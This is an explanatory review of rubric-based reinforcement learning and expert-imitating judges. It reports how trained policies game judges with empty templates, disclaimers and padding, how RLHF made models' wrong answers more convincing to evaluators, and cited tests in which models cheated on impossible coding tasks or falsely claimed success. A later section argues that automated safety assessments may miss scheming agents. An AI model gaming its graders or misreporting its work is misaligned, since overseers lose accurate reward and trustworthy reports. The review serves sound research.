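Experts are most useful where they know something that the papers leave out, such as a weakness they keep finding in submitted plans. These points can go into a general list that applies to every prompt, but that list isn't enough by itself. Generic criteria did poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments because they missed what each prompt required. Goel and colleagues found that both general and paper-specific criteria were necessary. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with both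 met 29.7% of criteria, compared with 20.9% when trained with only the general ones and 19.8% with only the paper-specific ones.

### How training exploits the judge's mistakes

A judge that grades the original model's outputs mostly correctly can still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model toward outputs that the judge overrates. To measure this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies graded the same outputs against the same criteria.

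The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. By the end, the panel found that the policy's answers didn't meet most of the criteria this judge newly credited. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

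The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but their judgements aren't ground truth. On HealthBench, which serves as an outside check, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for two things and the answer contains one.
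- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge infers a claim or a reason that the answer never gives.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer mentions the right topic, or a related concept, but not the specific point.

The vague control in the sycophancy plan could fall under either of the last two. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Two judges of similar strength will tend to make the same kinds of mistake, so replacing one with the other is unlikely to help much.

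Better judges and narrower criteria are the obvious remedies. An expert can split "measures yielding and updating on evidence" into two criteria, so that a plan that measures only one of them gets credit for only one. The judge can also be required to quote the passage that meets each criterion, although a policy may learn to write sentences for the judge to quote.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop that doesn't need a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compute how likely the policy would have been to write them with and without the rubric:

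Δ = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric)]

The average is per token. Δ is normally below zero and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or more, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no signal to stop. But Δ depends on how the policy interprets the rubric, so it has no obvious way to reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks.

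### When the rubric leaves something out

Suppose the expert forgets to include the sycophancy rubric's second criterion, on correcting wrong answers when given evidence. The plan with the designed control then scores a perfect 1 despite the missing measurement, however accurate the judge is.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw this problem in the medical run with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared the two without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

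The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria on correctness or on what to leave out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Adding claims to an answer makes it more likely to meet presence criteria, but also more likely to contain errors. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the evidence is correlational because they didn't train with a rebalanced rubric.

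Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without pitfalls in their rubrics. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Pitfalls may work better if experts write them after reading the policy's rollouts.

A length limit takes less work. The 750-word cap in the co-scientist study forces the policy to choose what to include, though it didn't keep the plans simple. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training. Another option is to rewrite the rubric during training as new weaknesses appear. With any of these remedies, the comparison without a rubric is worth repeating periodically, preferably with human experts, because it can expose omissions that grading against the rubric can't.

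### Empty text and saturated scores

A model can meet some criteria with text that has almost no content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion that requires the answer to recommend seeing a healthcare provider before acting. A stock disclaimer at the end of every answer meets it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work to mislead the judge, and the researchers then added criteria against this.

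Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked such a decline during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded its answers to separate test prompts using both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

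Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science prompts, every answer reached the length limit. Rewarding these templates is a shared error, because criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, and a template that satisfies the judge on one prompt earns credit on almost all of them.

By then, the average training reward was about 98% on medical prompts. At that level, rollouts provide little training signal because most of them meet most criteria. The advantages then depend on the few marks that still differ, including the judge's random mistakes.

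Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the few criteria on which rollouts differ. The stronger judge's late score on medical prompts fell to 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that these may be the criteria the policy is learning to game.

Their own remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All rollouts for a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Let δₖ be a rollout's mark on criterion k minus the group's average mark. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the rollout's weighted lead over its group has

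mean (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Suppose two rollouts each lead by 1 point, one from a single criterion and the other from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the lead's standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

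Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400–600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes that requirement only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes it half the time, and this improved the scores further.

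Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science prompts, ordinary training reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping at the right time therefore helped more than the new reward, but finding that time required a judge that costs 20 times as much per token. A trainer can afford to use that judge every 20 steps, but not on every rollout.

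The trainer can also look for these weaknesses before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to see when a policy begins to exploit each one. A simpler test is to write a few plans made of headings, disclaimers and promises of "appropriate controls", and have the judge grade them. If they score well, the policy has an easy way to earn reward without writing good plans.

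## Training against a model of the expert and updating it

A judge that takes too much compute to score every rollout can still show when the judge used in training has stopped being useful, and the trainer can use its verdicts to correct that judge. The same is true of human experts, who might grade a few hundred experiment plans while a training run uses around 100,000. Ye and Benton therefore train against a judge model that imitates the expert, and use the expert's time to keep the imitation accurate.

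### The update loop

The basic procedure is:

1. Train the policy against the cheap judge for a fixed number of steps, such as 50.
2. Have the expert grade a small sample of the policy's latest outputs, such as 100.
3. If the expert's scores have held up, return to step 1. If they have clearly fallen, stop.
4. Collect the expert's written critiques of outputs from the current policy.
5. Use the critiques to update the judge, either by rewriting its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
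6. Resume training against the updated judge.

The score from the model of the expert can't replace the check in step 2. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a flawed automatic checker's score ended at 0.940 while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The critiques in step 4 have to cover recent outputs because the judge's mistakes depend on what the policy writes. A judge trained only on the original model's plans may have had no examples of the padded or evasive plans that the policy produces later in training.

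### A stronger model in the expert's place

In the ceiling run, the expert has to grade every rollout. No team of human researchers could supply that many grades, so Ye and Benton used a strong language model as the expert and a weaker one as the policy.

In the first task, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for an alignment research proposal. The roughly 300 training proposals and 60 test proposals came from two research training programmes. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions and small enough for one person to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a critique of each plan and then scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

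In the second task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories on 500 training topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In both tasks, the cheap judge was a copy of the untrained policy. The table shows the performance gap recovered and, where the study reports it, the reduction in expert grades compared with the ceiling run.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) |
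|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge with the expert's grading prompt | 39% | 8% |
| Cheap judge with updated rubrics in its prompt | about 35%, 30 times fewer grades | up to 35%, 50 times fewer grades |
| Cheap judge after fine-tuning, smaller budgets | 100%, 10 times fewer grades | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer grades |
| Cheap judge after fine-tuning, largest budget | 100% | 100%, 3 times fewer grades |

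### Updating the prompt

For the rubric version, the expert model read ten outputs, along with its own critiques and the cheap judge's, and wrote a rubric to bring the two closer together. At each update, Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics, compared each one's scores with the expert's on 800 to 960 outputs, and averaged the scores from the best three.

This helped with stories, but almost all the improvement came before the second update. With plans, the rubrics recovered slightly less of the gap than the original prompt had. The difference is about 0.7 points on the expert's scale, too small to mean much with one or two training runs per method. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance.

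Putting a few of the expert's graded examples in the prompt worked even worse, because the policy over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics. Choosing separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert grades, but the same approach didn't help on plans.

In this study, choosing the outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed most for feedback was no better than choosing outputs at random.

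### Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques

Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights to make it write the critique and give the score that the expert would. The judge first trains on critiques of the original policy's outputs. Every few hundred steps, the expert grades a new batch and the judge trains again. Ye and Benton found these judges robust enough to update on a fixed schedule, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

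For experiment plans, 3,000 initial grades and another 1,500 every 250 steps were enough to recover the whole gap. For stories, the same numbers of grades, with updates every 500 steps, recovered about 80% of the gap. Recovering all of it took 20,000 initial grades and 10,000 more at each update.

When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story judge on a very small batch of critiques, its agreement with the expert fell, and then rose as they added more data. They recommend a first batch of about a thousand to ten thousand critiques.

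The first 3,000 grades alone would still take 1,600 hours of expert time and cost $75,000, at the 32 minutes and $25 per review that Si and colleagues recorded. The savings in the table are real, but they are measured against a number of grades that no human team could provide.

### Why written reasons make a better judge

Ye and Benton also trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on the latest stories, but the policy over-optimised against the judge within 200 steps, and the agreement soon collapsed again.

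Another version used the expert's critiques without the scores. The judge model read each critique and wrote its own assessment, and the researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique. They then fine-tuned the judge to produce the remaining assessments without seeing the critiques. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores.

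This is likely because a score doesn't show what the expert objected to. If a plan for studying sycophancy scores 45, the cause could be a missing control, a small sample or poor writing. A judge can often predict the score from a feature that only correlates with quality, such as length, and the policy can then exploit that feature. The judge is less able to rely on such features when the expert's critique names the missing control.

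The comparison doesn't prove this, because the score-only judge also gave its score without first writing an analysis, and either difference could explain its weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges that don't write out their reasoning, at four sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. According to a much larger judge, every policy trained against them was severely over-optimised by the end of training. Using a bigger judge in training raised the peak score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it.

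Good critiques are also harder to collect than scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains judges to write critiques similar to human ones, and describes collecting good ones as difficult and demanding of resources. Its automatic similarity measure was only about 86% accurate, which made training less stable.

### Advantage correlation

Before training against a judge, it would help to know whether its scores will lead the policy in the right direction. Ye and Benton estimate this with the advantage correlation. For each prompt, they compute every rollout's advantage twice, once from the expert's scores and once from the judge's, and correlate the two. They then average over prompts:

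ρ = average over prompts of [mean(A_expert · A_judge) / (std(A_expert) · std(A_judge))]

Suppose the policy writes four plans for one proposal.

| Plan | Expert's score | Judge's score | Expert's advantage | Judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| B | 60 | 90 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| C | 50 | 70 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 40 | 60 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The products of the advantages are about 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.8, and their average is 0.8. That is also the correlation, since the advantages already have a standard deviation of 1.

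Correlating raw scores across prompts can be misleading. Suppose the expert gives two plans for an easy proposal 82 and 78, and two plans for a hard one 42 and 38. The judge reverses the order within each pair, giving 78 and 82, then 38 and 42. The raw scores still correlate at 0.98 because both graders give higher scores to plans for the easy proposal. But the advantage correlation is −1, and training on the judge's scores would favour the plan the expert scored lower in each pair.

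The link to training comes from a simple approximation. If one step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the judge, the expert's average score changes by roughly

ΔJ ≈ η · mean(R_expert · A_judge)

where η is the size of the step and R_expert is the expert's score. A positive correlation therefore predicts improvement. Among judges produced in similar ways, those with a higher correlation usually did lead to better policies. But the approximation was too optimistic, and a related estimate that used the actual gradients often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling.

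One reason is that the correlation describes only the policy's current outputs. In the example, most of the agreement comes from plans C and D, which both graders dislike. Training makes those plans rare. Of the remaining two, the judge prefers B and the expert prefers A, so the correlation is now −1 even though the judge hasn't changed.

The approximation also misses sudden failures. Ye and Benton note that a policy can rapidly become incoherent, start to hallucinate or write far too much, and that these losses are larger and faster than the gains.

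Correlation also ignores how far apart the judge's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge slows down training if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in the judge's scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. GRPO rescales small score differences to a standard size, including differences due to chance. The story rubrics showed a similar weakness in later rounds, when the judge's scores were close to their maximum.

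### How much repeated updates can gain

The idea of studying over-optimisation with a model in the expert's place goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which also provides a formula for the rise and fall of the gold reward in reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficients α and β depend on the judge, and a larger β means over-optimisation lowers the reward more. The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, it peaks at about 2.2 when d is 7.4 and falls back to zero when d is 20.

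Suppose the trainer divides the same distance into k equal stretches and trains a new judge for each. If each new judge is as good for its stretch as the first was at the start, the final reward rises by βd·log k. In the example, a single update halfway to the peak would raise the reward from 2.2 to about 3.8.

Real updates are less effective than this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of judge training and policy training with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

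The best results came from training each new judge on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from its original state. When training continued from an over-optimised checkpoint, a better judge often did not correct the policy. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is why their loop checks for it so often.

The judge still needs updating even if the policy is retrained from scratch. When Ye and Benton trained a new story policy against fine-tuned judges from different rounds, training against the second and third judges recovered the full gap. Training against the first judge, which had only learned from the original policy's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the original policy's, so a test before training would not have revealed the difference.

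### What imitation leaves untested

Recovering 100% of the gap means only that the cheap judge matched Opus as a source of reward, including its mistakes. If Opus approves sycophancy plans that leave out the test of updating on evidence, it won't mention the omission in its critiques. The plans will still appear to improve on every check in step 2, and more grades from Opus can't expose the error that both judges share.

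Replacing Opus with human researchers would make the experiment more realistic but would not remove this limit. Leike (2023) points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that such experiments, known as sandwiching, are restricted to tasks that have trustworthy experts.

Human experts may also be harder to imitate. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points, but they all came from one model with one set of standards. A panel of researchers would add disagreements between its members. The plan judge may also have had an advantage because Haiku and Opus come from the same company and may have learned similar standards. The study covers only two tasks. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown whether the higher-scoring ones would have produced better experiments.

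### Dividing a fixed budget

Each expert grade can be used to update the judge or to check the policy. Ye and Benton didn't compare different ways of dividing the same budget of grades between the two, but their results suggest that the split should depend on the size of the budget.

Fine-tuning the judge on about 500 grades is unlikely to help, because the smallest successful runs used thousands and a small batch can make the judge worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar threshold for judges trained on pairwise comparisons, which were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. It therefore makes sense to use the most capable judge model available, write one rubric from about ten critiques, and use the remaining grades for checks. On experiment plans, the cheap judge recovered 39% of the gap without updates, as long as the expert's scores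 determined when to stop.

The trainer should avoid spending such a budget on choosing between rubrics. Measuring an advantage correlation cleanly takes on the order of a thousand grades, and most of the expert grades in the prompt-based runs were used to compare judges and check for over-optimisation.

A trainer with about 5,000 grades should use most of them for fine-tuning. Following the smaller Haiku run, the trainer could use 3,000 before training and 1,500 for an update after 250 steps. The remaining 500 would cover five checks of 100 plans, one every 100 steps.

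A larger first batch would probably add little. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the policy can move far enough from its starting point. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 comparisons raises that square root by about 4%. The law covers comparisons of outputs from a fixed policy, so it doesn't show how much an update would help. It is still a reason to save some grades for later outputs.

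A check with more plans can detect a smaller decline. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 plans has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A drop of 3 points, a sixth of the 18-point gap on experiment plans, would then be detectable. With 25 plans per check, the drop would have to be almost 6 points. Using the same proposals for every check makes the comparison more precise because differences in their difficulty cancel out.

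The expert's grades from a check can also help update the judge, so the expert should write a critique with each score. If a check shows a clear decline, the trainer should return to the last good checkpoint before resuming, since a better judge may not repair the damaged policy.

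## When experts approve work that is wrong

Human experts can share a blind spot, just as Opus and the judge trained to imitate it can. Suppose alignment researchers tend not to notice when a sycophancy research plan leaves out a test, such as whether the model still corrects itself when given evidence. Training on their approval can then make that omission more common.

### A reviewer as a filter

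Suppose a policy writes 1,000 research plans on sycophancy. Of these, 700 are sound, 200 have a visible flaw, such as a sample of only ten questions, and 100 have a hidden flaw because they omit the test. A reviewer approves 80% of the sound plans, 20% of those with the visible flaw and 90% of those with the hidden flaw. Plans without the test are approved most often because they are simpler and give the reviewer less to object to.

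The reviewer approves 690 plans, of which 40 have the visible flaw and 90 have the hidden one. Review reduces the share of flawed plans from 30% to 19%, but the hidden flaw now accounts for 69% of the flawed plans, up from a third.

The table shows which plans would pass if several reviewers with these approval rates decided independently and all had to approve.

| Reviewers who have approved | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Chance that another reviewer approves |
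|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| 1 | 81% | 6% | 13% | 78% |
| 2 | 83% | 1% | 15% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 82% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 83% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 86% |

When a reviewer approves a plan with a tiny sample, the mistake is random, and the next reviewer will probably catch it. The preference for plans without the test is a bias that reviewers share, so each additional reviewer repeats it.

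Training on approval can have the same effect as adding reviewers. If each round of training scales each kind of plan's share in proportion to its approval rate, the table's results for a given number of reviewers also describe the policy after that many rounds with a single reviewer. The share of sound plans peaks after two rounds while approval keeps rising, which is over-optimisation against the expert's approval. If the reviewer approved sound plans and plans with the hidden flaw equally often, the share of plans with the hidden flaw would level off at 12.5% instead of coming to dominate.

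Real experts can miss a large share of errors even when asked to look for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Noticing an error also had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

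### Evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy usually trains against a reward model that imitates human judgements. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so that they could count the human evaluators' mistakes.

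In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests.

For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preference data for chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests. The policies had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models.

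| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the chatbot-preference reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs became more convincing.

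The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were more tangled in structure, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

In a control experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the models on the gold reward instead. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

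The programming results also suggest that evaluators shared many of their mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with correctness. If their errors had been independent, the formula used earlier for expert panels would give a correlation with correctness of about 0.79 (√0.63). The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no judgements, but the gap is large, so averaging the verdicts of more evaluators would have left much of the error in place.

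### A disputed result and later tests

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the passage questions. During training, the code cut the passages so short that the policy didn't have enough information to determine the answer in 86–88% of examples. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so the reward couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The policy could therefore learn little except how to sound right.

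They repeated the training with the chatbot-preference reward, but this time they supplied the full passages, used a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

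Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect in that experiment.

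In that version, the original authors reply that many developers truncate text this way. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long document.

Because of the critique, the original numbers are a poor guide to how much ordinary chatbot training misleads people. The reply matters more for research judgement, where often nobody has access to the equivalent of the passage. Neither the reviewer nor the policy can look up whether a plan proposes the right experiment, but the policy can still learn to write a convincing plan. How strongly this happens with research plans is unknown.

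The later paper *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern. It measured how often people made poor decisions after consulting an AI assistant in a marketplace task. RLHF made paltering, which is misleading people with selective but true statements, more harmful to those decisions, while vague wording became less misleading. Paltering is hard for a reviewer to catch because each statement is correct.

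Problems have also appeared outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed models to mislead users, but distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid annotators.

One remedy is to collect feedback after people have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome of following a model's advice before asking for a rating. In its human study, a policy trained this way served users' true interests better than one trained with ordinary RLHF. The equivalent for a research plan is to run the experiment before collecting feedback.

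### Scores before and after the experiments

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* reports an experiment in which researchers each carried out one of 43 project ideas in language processing. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Reviewers had scored the written ideas in an earlier study. Each of the 43 researchers received a random idea from their preferred topics, without knowing who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as datasets, but not the proposed method.

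Another 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Criterion | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

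Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four criteria. Afterwards, they scored lower on all four, although these differences were not significant when the researchers treated each idea as one data point. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every criterion.

The results show signs of both noise and shared bias. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, so the first reviews barely predicted which ideas would do well. Random differences between reviewers could produce such low correlations, and with so few ideas the true values could be moderately higher. But the average effectiveness score for the 24 AI ideas also fell by almost two points after execution. Random differences would mostly cancel out in that average, so the drop suggests that reviewers shared a tendency to overrate the AI ideas.

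This is partly because reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines and unsuitable metrics that the first reviewers had overlooked. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

Six of the AI ideas also included evaluations by human participants, which the researchers couldn't afford and replaced with automatic ones. For one of these ideas, the proposed study with native speakers was a major reason for the high excitement scores. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions, so such proposals explain only a small part of the gap.

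The later scores are still expert opinions, though based on much better evidence. The ideas were all about prompting techniques, which are relatively quick to test, and the AI model dates from 2024. Nobody had trained it on these reviewers' scores. The study therefore found a bias that training on approval could exploit, but didn't test whether training would do so.

### The argument about automated alignment research

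Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. They argue that the plan can fail even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it:

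1. **The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people misjudge.** Because a direct test would be too dangerous, researchers have to judge how much an honesty test, or an experiment on a weaker model, reveals about the next agent, and how to combine many such results.
2. **Training on approval hides the errors.** If reviewers make systematic mistakes on these tasks, agents learn to produce work with the errors that reviewers miss.
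3. **Agents' errors are harder to find than those of human researchers.** Approval shapes the agents' work more strongly, and they make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.
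4. **The errors occur together.** Agents share weights, training data and reward models, while reviewers share biases and papers share methods. Treating their results as independent makes the combined evidence look stronger than it is.
5. **Later results may come too late to correct the errors.** In most fields, further experiments expose mistakes. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

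Errors that occur together can have a very large effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers test it. Each paper always clears a safe agent, but has a 10% chance of clearing a scheming one. If the papers fail independently, all ten will clear a scheming agent only once in ten billion times. After ten favourable papers, the probability that the agent is scheming is about 1 in 40 billion.

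Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every paper clears a scheming agent. Each paper's total chance of clearing a scheming agent is still 10%. But after ten favourable papers, the probability of scheming is about 1.2%, compared with 2.4% after one, and further papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it. Even if each paper's estimate of its own uncertainty is correct, treating the papers as independent would understate the probability of scheming by a factor of hundreds of millions.

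Such dependencies are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs isn't enough. A few key papers are easier to combine, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment then depends on that agent's judgement.

### Which steps have data behind them

There is good evidence that experts misjudge research. Independent reviewers often disagree, and in the execution study they overrated a whole class of ideas. But none of this evidence comes from safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues rely on historical cases, such as belief in the aether, to argue that research judgement can fail systematically.

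The evidence that training on approval hides errors comes mainly from tasks other than research. It includes the disputed passage experiment, the programming experiment, and the rubric-trained medical model whose reward rose as its answers became less accurate. No one has yet trained a model on human experts' approval of research and then counted the errors those experts missed.

There is less evidence that agents' errors are harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These faults are serious, but the developers detected them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify.

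Several experiments show different AI systems making the same errors, though not in research papers. *OSReward* (2026) examined 27 AI judges of computer-operating agents and found that the dominant type of error was accepting a failed attempt as a success. A panel of such judges would tend to make the same error.

Models can also copy errors from one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models revised their answers after reading other models' answers. On questions about common misconceptions, their average endorsement of a particular wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 when they saw no other answers to 0.33 when all the others gave that answer. It fell to 0.09 when the others answered correctly. Research agents that read one another's papers could spread mistakes in the same way, even if they had different weights.

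The claim that corrections would come too late is a prediction about future systems. Whether it is correct depends on how suddenly dangerous behaviour appears and whether less harmful failures give warning first.

### Training on tasks that have answers

One proposal is to stop training on approval and instead train on tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to research judgement. Some people expect this to happen as developers train models on a wider range of these tasks, and they cite the fact that models already write well as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, so models could have learned it from good feedback. The models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the feedback is wrong.

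This approach relies on the assumptions that getting better at the training task also means getting better at the real one, and that this remains true when the agent faces new problems. Nobody can check the first assumption directly without a way to score the real task.

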